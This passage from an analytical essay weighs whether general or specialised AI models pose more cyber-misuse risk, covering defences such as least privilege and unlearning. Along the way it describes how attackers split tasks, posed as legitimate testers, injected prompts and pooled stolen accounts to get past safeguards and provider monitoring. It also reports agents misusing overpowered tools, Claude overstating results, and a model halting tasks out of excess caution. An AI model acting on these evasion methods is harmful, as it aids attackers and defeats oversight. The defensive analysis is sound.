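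Researchers already have some of what they need to compare a single agent with a specialised team. OpenAI's cyber version of GPT-5.5, for example, writes more working exploits than the general model. But nobody seems to have tested whether that advantage lasts through a whole attack, where a better exploit is useless if the agent never gets the password. The persuasion half of the test is harder to build, because simulated employees may not react as people do and a realistic test on real employees would have to deceive them. Heiding and colleagues' trial used volunteers instead, but it ended when they clicked a link.

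The test should also record how much skill and time the human operator needed. Two arrangements could break into the same number of companies even if a beginner could use only one of them, and success rates alone would not show this difference.

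## How much of the risk comes from tools and access rather than from the model's breadth?

A language model without tools only produces text. On one view, the harm an AI system can do therefore depends mainly on what someone has connected it to, rather than on how broad the model is. If a criminal gave a small model that can write only plausible office emails control of a finance director's hijacked email account, the model might get the accounts team to pay a false invoice. The best general model, in a chat window with no access to accounts or the internet, could do nothing until a person acted on its advice.

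Two experiments described earlier fit this view. In Miao and colleagues' phishing simulation, it mattered more whose account the attacker used than how many accounts there were. Singer and colleagues made attacks far more successful by changing only the scaffold.

Some kinds of access are much harder to get than others, though. Anyone can download a network scanner for free, but an attacker has to steal or buy a finance director's password.

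### The November 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented real case. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them before Anthropic banned its accounts. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September.

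The group ran Claude Code on a computer set up for security testing and connected it to network scanners, password crackers and other open-source programs that legitimate testers use. A person chose each target. The scaffold then split the attack into small technical jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude, tracked the results and moved the attack from stage to stage. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it to get in. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

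The group built little new beyond the connections between existing tools. It used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 categories in the ATT&CK database, but Guru and colleagues found dozens of medium-risk users with a similar profile, and they attribute the group's maximum risk score to the scaffold, which let Claude chain the stages together and act on what it found without waiting for a person.

That explanation is plausible, but the score only weakly supports it. The score also reflects threat and impact, so a state group that broke into government agencies would probably have scored highly even with a much cruder scaffold.

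The tools also don't explain why this attack happened in 2025 and not years earlier. Hackers already had free scanners and password crackers, but they lacked a model that could operate them for hours and a convenient way to connect it. In a shorter announcement of the campaign, Anthropic says that each phase required intelligence, the ability to act in a loop, and tools. If an attack needs all three, nobody can say what percentage of the risk comes from each, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. We can only ask which of them was missing before.

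The group may not have needed a broad model. Claude did sort the stolen data by intelligence value and write records that let other operators take over, and a model trained only to write exploits might have done neither well. But none of the six phases Anthropic describes involved deceiving an employee. The operators' main deception was to tell Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company. A model specialised in security work might have carried out most of the attack in the same scaffold.

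Even with good tools, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Yet by September 2026 Anthropic had found this way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. As scaffolds become free to download, having one will do less to distinguish dangerous attackers from the rest.

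### Interface and access

In the study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference in risk between people who used only the chat interface, only coding agents or only the programming interface, through which a customer's own software sends requests to the model. About 80% of the users had misused Claude Code. Coding agents can run commands, so if tool access decided how dangerous a user was, people who used them should have looked more dangerous than people who only chatted.

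This result counts against a simple version of the tool argument, but the interface is a crude measure of what a model can access. Someone in a chat window can copy commands into another program by hand, and someone using the programming interface may have built a scaffold as elaborate as the espionage group's. Two people using the same coding agent can also connect it to very different systems.

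Work inside a victim's network was a better guide to risk, as the figures for lateral movement suggested. Some techniques were three to five times as common among the highest-risk users as among users in general, including copying stored passwords from a compromised machine and logging in to other machines remotely. An attacker must first get into a real victim's network to do either. However, the link may be partly built into the risk score, since the score takes account of impact.

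An attacker can do a lot with a single point of access. Anthropic reports that one suspected ShinyHunters criminal used a stolen developer token, a code that lets software log in, to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another group broke into a software provider and used that access to steal data from roughly 200 of its customers. A better model might have shortened the three-hour attack, but without the token the attacker would have had to find another way in.

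### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also argue for looking beyond the model, but for a different reason. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they point out that whether a request is dangerous usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. A phishing email might mention a close project deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, just as ordinary work emails do. The harmful part is the attachment, which the attacker never has to show the model. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write any emails.

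Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument to whole attacks in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. An attack might involve reading social media profiles, picking out people who share a lot, writing to them and logging in with the passwords they give away. They argue that none of these tasks is inherently malicious and the harm comes from how the attacker's own code combines them. A model could judge its user's intentions better if it knew much more about the user, but it would then hold personal data that someone could steal. They would rather put the main defences in email filters, browsers and operating systems, where attacks arrive.

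The espionage campaign fits this argument well. Its operators gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, and kept the overall purpose in their own software.

But the argument is about where to put defences, so it doesn't follow that a model's abilities are unimportant. Two emails can look equally innocent and still differ in how many people they fool. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wanted testers to give early warning if AI became able to automate an attack chain from social media research through phishing to account takeover and theft. That is very close to the combination of skills at issue here. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they also accept that attackers can use a new ability without the organisational changes that slow companies down.

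The argument is weaker for exploits than for emails, because a request for a working exploit against a particular company's server reveals more about its purpose than a request for a polite reminder email. The model could still misjudge that purpose, since security testers make such requests too. The argument is also weaker when one agent carries out the whole attack, because the agent's record then contains the context that a single request lacks. An attacker can hide that context by dividing up the work, as the espionage group did, but loses some of the convenience of using one agent.

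Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules don't help anyone decide which belong where. They disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse images, and don't regard training models to refuse as useless. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) more usefully distinguishes between a model, a product built on it, and the system in which the product runs, including any monitoring.

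### How breadth can bring more access

A capable agent can add to an attacker's access during an attack, whereas the tool argument treats that access as fixed beforehand. The French-speaking hacktivist mentioned earlier used Claude to develop an exploit and a test environment for it in the same session. Anthropic reports that, after finding a flaw that allowed uploads to another victim's web server, the hacktivist built a hidden backdoor for that server on the spot. A model that could only persuade people would not have helped with either task, but a specialised code model might have, so these cases show the value of coding ability more than of breadth.

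Writing code doesn't give an agent a password it doesn't know or an email account that colleagues already trust. It has to get these from someone, and breadth helps it do so. An agent that can both deceive people and exploit software can ask an employee for a password or look for one on a compromised machine, and can switch if the first approach fails. But it still needs some access to start with. In the July 2026 tests, AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access, and without it Mythos 5 could not have created accounts or written to anyone outside.

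A model's breadth can also lead a company to give it more access. An agent that only sorts invoices needs only the invoice folder, but a company can't list in advance the permissions an assistant will need for whatever its staff might ask, so it may connect email, files, calendars and payments at once. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that because agents are valuable for their flexibility, developers are tempted to give them many tools and credentials from the start. An attacker who takes control of such an assistant could use those permissions to do damage, even if the attack needs very little of the model's range.

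Many agents also use more power than they need. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 tasks with six tools each. Any of the six could complete the task, but three had more power than it required. To change an employee's manager, for instance, an agent could use the normal personnel system or bypass that system's checks by writing directly to the database. The ordinary tools failed with a temporary error at first. Six of the models turned to a more powerful tool too early in over 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 10%, usually after an ordinary tool had failed. It chose a powerful tool first in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

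### Giving an agent only the access it needs

Security engineers have long addressed excessive access through least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the permissions its job requires. For an agent, this can mean limiting which tools it is given, when it may use them, what it may do with them, how much data it gets back and how much authority it can pass to another agent.

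These limits mainly guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports tests of four widely used models connected to real tools. Attacks succeeded about 91% of the time on average against agents that chose one step at a time, and 79% against agents that planned first.

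Limiting which tools an agent can use is often not enough. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a landlord's notice and raises the user's monthly rent payment. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the notice to redirect a different regular payment to the attacker's account. Both actions use the same tool, so a rule that simply allows the tool would not prevent the theft. A useful rule has to specify which payment the agent may change and how.

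Sharma and colleagues tested five defences on 97 harmless tasks like this one. They checked how each defence handled actions the task didn't need, including those the benchmark's attacks would require, whether or not an agent would have attempted them. They also measured how many tasks agents completed with and without each defence.

| Defence | How it limits the agent | Attacks it would allow | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
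|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Tracks where data came from and checks what the agent may do with it | 16 of 609 | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Permission Assistant | A model compares each action with the user's request | 25 of 609 | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| Progent | A model writes rules for the task and updates them as results arrive | 34 of 609 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | A model writes the rules once, at the start | 46 of 609 | 85.6% | 50.5% |
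| Claude Code's Auto mode | A classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or out of bounds | 74 of 581 | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| Simple list of permitted tools | Allows the tools the task needs, used in any way | 99 of 609 | Not measured | Not measured |

Even the simple list would have stopped most of the attacks, and every defence did better. Some of the attacks that a defence allowed might still have failed, because the agent could have ignored the hidden instructions. The loss of usefulness varied far more than the protection did. Progent did not reduce usefulness in this test, while AC4A prevented the agent from completing about a third of the tasks. When a smaller model wrote AC4A's rules, the loss grew to 46 percentage points.

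Counting attacks treats a harmless extra read like a stolen payment, so Sharma and colleagues also calculated a weighted measure:

leakage = total weight of unneeded actions allowed ÷ total weight of unneeded actions tested

The weights rise from 1 for a reversible action that affects only the user to 27 for an irreversible one involving money or other people. Auto mode scored 0.30. The other four defences scored between 0.08 and 0.11, too close to rank with confidence. The simple list scored 0.36. A list written from the correct answers, specifying exact amounts and recipients, scored 0.002 but still blocked a necessary step in 21 of 92 tasks. The main difficulty is therefore working out what a task needs before the agent does it, which is likely to be harder for a general assistant than for an agent with one fixed job.

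An easier approach is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated Yang and colleagues' tasks with eight models. Labels alone mostly led the models to try the ordinary tools first and then use a powerful one anyway. Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least power necessary. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

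Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used excessive power, but its caution also kept it from finishing most tasks. Without labels or the extra instruction, it completed only about 20% of them, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once and then stopped, when a second attempt would have worked. Newer models may handle such errors better, but Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels can't replace limits enforced outside the model, since an agent can ignore a label.

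Splitting the work among specialised agents makes it easier to give each one narrow access, but their permissions can combine. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines this problem across a company's agents. Suppose one agent can read customer records and another can send email, but neither can do both. If the first can pass text to the second, an attacker who controls the first may be able to get the records emailed out.

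### Who sets the limits?

All these defences depend on the person who sets up the agent wanting it to stay within limits. Honest companies do want this, and attackers target their agents. The Russian-speaking criminal stole an AI company's keys by feeding malicious instructions to the company's automated testing system, which then handed over the credentials it held. The criminal tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days, according to Anthropic. If the testing system had held only a temporary key with a low spending limit, the theft would have been worth much less.

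An attacker who sets up an agent has no reason to restrict it. The espionage group ran Claude Code on its own machine, chose the tools and decided which stolen passwords the agent could use. Anthropic could ban the group's accounts, but it could not control the programs on the group's machine. Software like Progent would not have helped, because the group would not have installed it.

The victim can still limit what the attacker's agent reaches. In the customer records example, the attacker needs an exploit only because the employee's account can't open the records. If the company let every employee read them, the password would be enough, and the attacker could get it with a model that only writes phishing emails.

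## Is one general model easier to police than many models?

A model's provider, like the victim, can limit an attacker's agent. While the attacker is using its model, the provider can read the requests, refuse them and close the account. If the attacker seeking the customer records uses one company's general model for everything, that company has a record of the research on the staff, the emails and the exploit. With a different company's model for each job, each company may have a record of only one of the three.

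This is an argument for having every ability in one model. But an attacker who gets past that model's safeguards may then get help with every stage of the attack.

### What a provider can learn from the whole record

Many requests that are useful to an attacker look ordinary on their own, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out. OpenAI calls them a "gray zone" and looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each exchange separately. In one case from 2025, ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests. The developer then asked for components that also have lawful uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. But the developer used only a few accounts and kept returning to the same code. OpenAI took this as a sign of continuing development and closed the accounts.

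A refused request is also useful evidence, because it gives an investigator a reason to recheck the harmless-looking requests from the same account. If the attacker had sent the openly harmful request to one company and the harmless-looking ones to another, the second company would not have had that evidence.

A provider may also notice an operation early. Anthropic points out that social media companies usually see an influence campaign once its posts are circulating, while an AI company may see people planning and writing it. Anthropic traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one account run by a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Anthropic removed the account before they had built a genuine audience. The ban may not be the only reason they lacked one, because most of the influence campaigns Anthropic finds attract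 little attention.

Investigators without the model's records have much less evidence. When Google Threat Intelligence Group found the criminals' exploit for bypassing two-factor authentication, it inferred from the code's style and an invented severity score in it that an AI model had helped. It did not believe the model was Google's own Gemini, but it did not identify which model it was.

A provider that holds the whole record may still act too late. The espionage group described earlier had already broken into several organisations when Anthropic banned it.

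### One model as a single point of failure

The opposing argument draws on research into what happens when many systems depend on the same model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a broadly trained model that developers adapt to many tasks, and used "homogenization" for the trend towards building many applications in the same way. Machine learning let developers use one learning algorithm for many jobs, deep learning let them use one network design, and foundation models let them use one trained model.

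Homogenisation means that an improvement to the shared model can benefit everything built on it. It also creates what Bommasani and colleagues call "single points of failure", because every adapted model inherits the original's flaws. Stanford HAI, the institute that houses the group, says developers can concentrate their work on robustness in a few models, but a security flaw in one of them can spread harm to many applications. Repairs may also be slow. Stanford CRFM's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) warns that a widely used underlying model is hard to change, which delays the response to new problems.

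Failures are correlated when one makes another more likely. The idea is older than language models. For example, if every computer on a network runs the same software, a single exploit can bring down the network. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea for automated decisions in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgements would.

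Much of this research concerns people whom automated systems wrongly reject, such as a job applicant whom every employer turns down because they all use the same software. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that systems trained on shared data appeared more likely to fail the same people. In misuse, the system makes the opposite error and accepts someone it should have refused, but the mechanism could be similar. A trick that gets a general model to write phishing emails may also get it to write exploits, and it might work in other companies' products that run on the same model.

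#### Needing every model or only one

Separate models are not automatically safer, though. Suppose, for illustration, that each model's safeguards have a 10% chance of containing a flaw the attacker can use. The attacker might need two specialised models, one for the emails and one for the exploit, and would then have to defeat both sets of safeguards. Or there might be ten interchangeable general models on the market, and the attacker would have to defeat the safeguards of only one.

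| What the attacker needs | Chance of success if safeguards fail independently | Chance of success if safeguards always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| One general model | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two specialised models | 1% | 10% |
| Any one of ten general models | 65% | 10% |

Splitting the abilities between two models helps a great deal if their safeguards are independent and the attacker has no substitute for either model. Many models that can each do everything are much worse than one, because the attacker only needs to get past the weakest safeguards. But if the same attacks work on every model, splitting the abilities doesn't help, and many fully capable models are no riskier than one.

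Real models fall somewhere between the two columns. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, particularly if they share a developer or a basic design. More accurate models also made more similar errors. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. The figure can't go into the table because it measures wrong answers on a test, not failed safeguards, but it shows that models bought from two companies may not be independent.

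Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, can make the overlap worse. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, found that models distilled from the same parent tended to share weaknesses, so it took fewer different attacks to defeat a whole group of them. If an exploit model and a persuasion model were both distilled from one general model, an attack that defeats one might therefore be more likely to defeat the other.

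A provider can also build variety into a single system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that several different algorithms combined into one can perform at least as well as they do separately, and often better. A provider could apply this idea by putting separate checks for hacking and fraud around its general model, so that a failure in one would not disable the other.

But the checks have to differ from the model they guard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when the same model writes, defends and tests software, it is likely to miss the same flaws in each role. A provider that used copies of its general model to monitor that model could have the same problem. Adding more copies might even give false reassurance. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that agents sharing a base model can all fail on the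 same input and appear reliable because they agree.

### When no safeguard has to fail

Attackers don't always have to defeat a safeguard, although the table assumes they do. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that combinations of models succeeded at misuse more often than either model did alone. In one test of models available in 2024, a combination succeeded 43% of the time, compared with about 3% or less for each model by itself.

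A developer that tests only its own model can therefore honestly report a low risk even when the model adds a good deal to what attackers can do. The result can also go out of date without any change to the model if another company releases one that complements it. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers test combinations of models, and continue testing for as long as a model is in use.

This finding suggests that many models would be harder to police than one. Each provider would see only requests that its own model could reasonably accept, and no single record would show what the requests were for. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters that when attackers use several models, each company gets "just a glimpse" of the operation, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*.

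Users also move to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic reports that staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to distil the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up after its safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. Zhipu was copying models, not using them for attacks, but a criminal could choose a model in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 is also an Anthropic model, so even a single provider may offer models with unequal protection.

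### Who is behind the account?

A complete record is less useful if the provider doesn't know whose activity it shows. Criminals steal customers' API keys in large numbers. Anthropic says a thief gains something to sell, computing power at someone else's expense, and cover, because the activity appears under the owner's name.

The French-speaking hacktivist described earlier ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, so the attack requests were mixed with those of the keys' legitimate owners. One of the suspected ShinyHunters criminals used a single victim's key for about three weeks, while breaking into a French retail chain and continuing an attack on a charity. Much of this work went through one provider, as the argument for visibility requires, but the requests came through honest customers' accounts. Anthropic eventually detected and stopped both operations. But cancelling a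 stolen key interrupts the victim's business, and the attacker can still switch to another stolen key.

Some criminal groups now steal AI access purely to sell it. Brokers pass the stolen keys to unofficial resellers, who replace each one as it runs out. Google Threat Intelligence Group also found attackers using software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, and experimenting with tools that open new accounts automatically. Pooling can spread one person's attack over many accounts and mix several people's requests in one account, which would make misuse harder to spot for a provider that reviews each account separately. Google suggests that providers look for signs of pooling in network data, which could connect accounts even when names and payment details differ.

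Banning individual accounts may achieve little. The largest networks Anthropic describes illustrate this, although they were copying Claude rather than attacking anyone. According to Anthropic, Alibaba reached Claude through a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together.

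Hidden intermediaries can also show a provider requests it never expected to see. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic over ten days. One user, probably connected to the Chinese military, was using what they thought was Kimi to analyse camera footage of a person under surveillance. Someone who chose a Chinese model to avoid American scrutiny could therefore have appeared in an American company's records, although under an account Moonshot controlled.

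Distillation can also move abilities from a supervised model to an open-weight one that no provider watches. Meserole (2026) warns in *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, that a distilled model can gain its parent's capabilities but not its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse it if its developer releases it openly. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, a provider can't solve the problem by blocking only requests about hacking. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, but the loss of supervision is still real.

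### Can providers combine what they know?

If an attack is spread across several providers, each sees only part of it, but they could piece together more by sharing what they see. Two linked influence operations show that such sharing can be valuable but slow. OpenAI disrupted the first, which it called "A2Z", in 2024. It linked that operation to a later one on Claude only in 2025, after Anthropic had found and exposed the later one.

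Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already made a more formal arrangement in March 2025, when they signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists these as weaknesses in advanced models, threats involving unauthorised access or manipulation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. All six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have joined, according to Meserole, who runs the Forum.

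It is hard to tell how much the agreement has achieved. In an outside assessment in November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, called the details of its implementation and use unclear. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged information about security flaws, collections of methods of bypassing safeguards, and better safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests with both harmful and legitimate uses, which OpenAI calls the grey zone. The Forum says this helped firms make their models safer, but it doesn't report how many attackers were identified or operations stopped.

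The agreement is better suited to fixing shared weaknesses than to tracking one attacker across companies. It clearly covers a newly discovered way past safeguards, but it may not cover an ordinary paying customer who asks one company for a polite email and another for code, since neither request necessarily involves unauthorised access or manipulation of a model. The companies would first have to suspect the customer and then find a detail linking the two accounts.

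Sharing has expanded since then, mainly to protect the companies' own models. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced plans in April to exchange information through the Forum about Chinese efforts to copy their models. The shared information could also help against other misuse, because attackers and copiers use some of the same stolen keys and resellers.

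In a more direct example, from Anthropic's September 2026 report, the company banned the operators of the fraudulent dating apps, then sent its findings to the other AI companies whose models had handled images and suggested replies. It also gave Apple and Google details that could help them identify the apps in their stores. Anthropic doesn't report what the recipients did, but this kind of sharing could stop an operation built on several models, since a ban by one company would leave the rest of it running.

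The Forum's members do not currently include xAI or any Chinese developer, but it plans to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership. Meserole also told Congress that companies need clearer guidance on what competitors may share under antitrust and export control law. Even a perfect sharing agreement would not cover attackers who run open-weight models themselves.

### When each argument wins

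One general model is easier to police when attackers can use it only through accounts the provider can link to them, and have no comparable model to turn to after a ban. The provider must also review each attacker's requests together and act before the attacker has what they need. Under those conditions, the person seeking the customer records would leave evidence of both the deception and the break-in with one company, which could stop both.

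A general model is a single point of failure, which matters more when the same safeguard protects every task, many products depend on the model, and repairs take a long time to reach them. Stolen access makes this worse because the attacker keeps all the model's abilities while the provider can no longer tell who is using them. In these cases, dividing the abilities among specialised models would be safer, provided that the attacker needed all of the models, their safeguards failed in different ways, and their providers shared information.

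Today's market meets neither set of conditions well. Several companies sell models that can both write the email and attempt the exploit, so an attacker banned by one provider can try another. Capable open-weight models are also available to anyone who wants to avoid providers.

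## Would narrower models or restricted access reduce the risk?

Since providers can't reliably stop an attacker who has a capable general model, developers could try to limit the abilities available to attackers. They could build narrow systems from the start, remove a dangerous ability from a general model, or keep the ability and check who uses it. Each option has drawbacks for honest users, and much depends on whether anyone can separate the ability to hack from the ability to code, or the ability to deceive people from the ability to talk to them.

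### Narrow systems by design

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the best-known case for many bounded systems. It proposes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that mostly do bounded jobs, such as translating a text or designing a machine. Some of them would develop new services when people asked for them. Studies of advanced AI at the time typically assumed a single powerful agent with its own goals. In Drexler's proposal, nobody would have to put every ability in one agent, because no single job needs them all. Developers could test each part separately, limit the information it gets and have independent systems check each other's work.

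Some of this also applies to misuse. Someone who hijacks a translation service gets only translations, and a company that tests an exploit-writing service knows what harm to look for. But Drexler's main concern was an agent that pursues dangerous goals nobody intended, whereas in a criminal attack a person supplies the goal. Drexler accepts that AI services could empower bad actors, but says other services could help people detect and defend against them.

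Drexler also intends the collection of services to be comprehensive, which he equates with "general", and expects one service to coordinate the rest behind a seamless interface. An attacker with access to that coordinator could ask for a password and an exploit in the same request, much as they could with a single general agent. Splitting the abilities among services therefore reduces misuse only if someone also controls who may connect them.

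Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the most acute dangers come from systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at once, rather than from breadth alone. Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of such systems, who would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Systems that lacked one of the three properties, such as self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, could stay under ordinary liability, which depends on fault. Aguirre would also cap the computing power used to train and run models, which would limit broad and narrow ones alike.

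Aguirre's essay is mainly about loss of control, war and concentration of power, but it also covers misuse. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find a team of chemists, pay them and persuade them to do something plainly wrong. An AI system could provide the same skill without being reluctant to help, just as a general model can replace a criminal's partner. Aguirre lists this, along with more effective scams and phishing, among the risks that would remain if developers instead built "Tool AI", which would be more controllable. In a footnote, he suggests that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

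The same reasoning applies to exploit writing. A specialised security model might have carried out most of the November 2025 espionage campaign, yet its developer could face lighter liability because the model is narrow. A broad chatbot that can't act on its own could also qualify, and an attacker could connect the two. Liability of this kind would still discourage the product that helps beginners most, a single capable agent that can plan and carry out a whole attack. It would do less to hinder professionals, who can assemble the parts themselves.

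Narrow systems also have to compete with broader ones. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AI systems that only support human decisions will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than ones that act on their own. That argument concerns autonomy, and a narrow system can be autonomous too. Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (comprehensive AI services) addresses breadth more directly, arguing that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. For example, an exploit service good enough for professional defenders would already be dangerous by itself, and customers would probably choose a general model over a weaker service.

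Aguirre points out that some of the most capable AI systems are narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about one hundred-thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-4. But predicting a protein's shape is an unusually well-defined task. Defending a company from cyberattacks involves reading code, working out what it was meant to do and explaining the problem to colleagues. OpenAI's general GPT-5.6 Sol beat OpenAI's cyber version at that sort of work.

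### Removing one ability from a general model

A developer can keep a subject out of a model by filtering it out of the training data, or can train the finished model to lose its knowledge of the subject, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning takes less compute, but someone who has the weights can often reverse it with a little more training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering lasts longer. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents on areas of biology that could be relevant to weapons. Software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, and in one version a small language model then checked some of them so that harmless ones could be kept. The stricter version, without this check, removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training data. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing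 power as training.

The filtered models knew little about the removed subject and did as well as before on unrelated tests. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training them for 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The models still showed substantial resistance, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards.

But the models could use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, an additional safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, prevented this. No defence withstood further training and supplied documents together. This weakness matters for hacking because an agent with web access can look up a published software flaw, and may need only the skill to exploit it.

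Filtering training data seems to work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge token by token, which did less damage to other abilities than dropping whole documents. In their largest models, learning the same amount about medicine took 7,000 times as much training compute with filtering as without it.

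However, filters miss some harmful text, and a developer who also wants a version with the ability has to train a second model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Jones and Anil (2025) tried to deal with the missed text by steering the unwanted knowledge into a known set of parameters and then deleting those parameters. They used this method to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many further training steps as after a standard unlearning method.

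Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, addressed both problems with a method called GRAM, which adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a cybersecurity paper, the cybersecurity module always learns from it, but the shared core learns from it only some of the time. Much of the knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can later switch off. In simplified form, each layer computes:

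output = core(*x*) + *m₁* × module₁(*x*) + … + *mₖ* × moduleₖ(*x*)

Here *x* is the layer's input, and each *m* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, one training run can give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model, while filtering would need a separate run for each version.

In models with 800 million parameters, GRAM produced five versions that roughly matched five separately filtered models, with a fifth as much training. This was largely true in models with up to 5 billion parameters. GRAM also resisted attempts to restore the removed subjects, but Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens of further training in these attempts, far fewer than O'Brien and colleagues did.

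GRAM removed subjects more effectively than filtering when half the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text on a subject equally well. The removed subjects scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Even with GRAM, the model did as well on those subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, so the removal was far from complete.

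#### Can anyone separate hacking from coding?

GRAM's results are directly relevant to hacking because cybersecurity was one of the four subjects. But the cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and ordinary code in most programming languages stayed in the shared core. The experiment shows that a developer can remove part of what a model learns from security papers. It doesn't show that the model becomes worse at writing exploits, because Roland and colleagues measured how well it predicted text. They also warn that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

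To be useful here, unlearning would have to remove a model's ability to write exploits and keep the rest of its programming ability. Studies have removed both less and more than that. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a method that makes a model much worse at answering questions about offensive cybersecurity, with little effect on its general computing knowledge, but answering questions about attacks is not the same as carrying them out. *Reveal and Release* (2025) describes removing programming itself. The model's maths ability survived, but its score on one set of programming problems fell to zero, which would make it unsuitable as a coding assistant.

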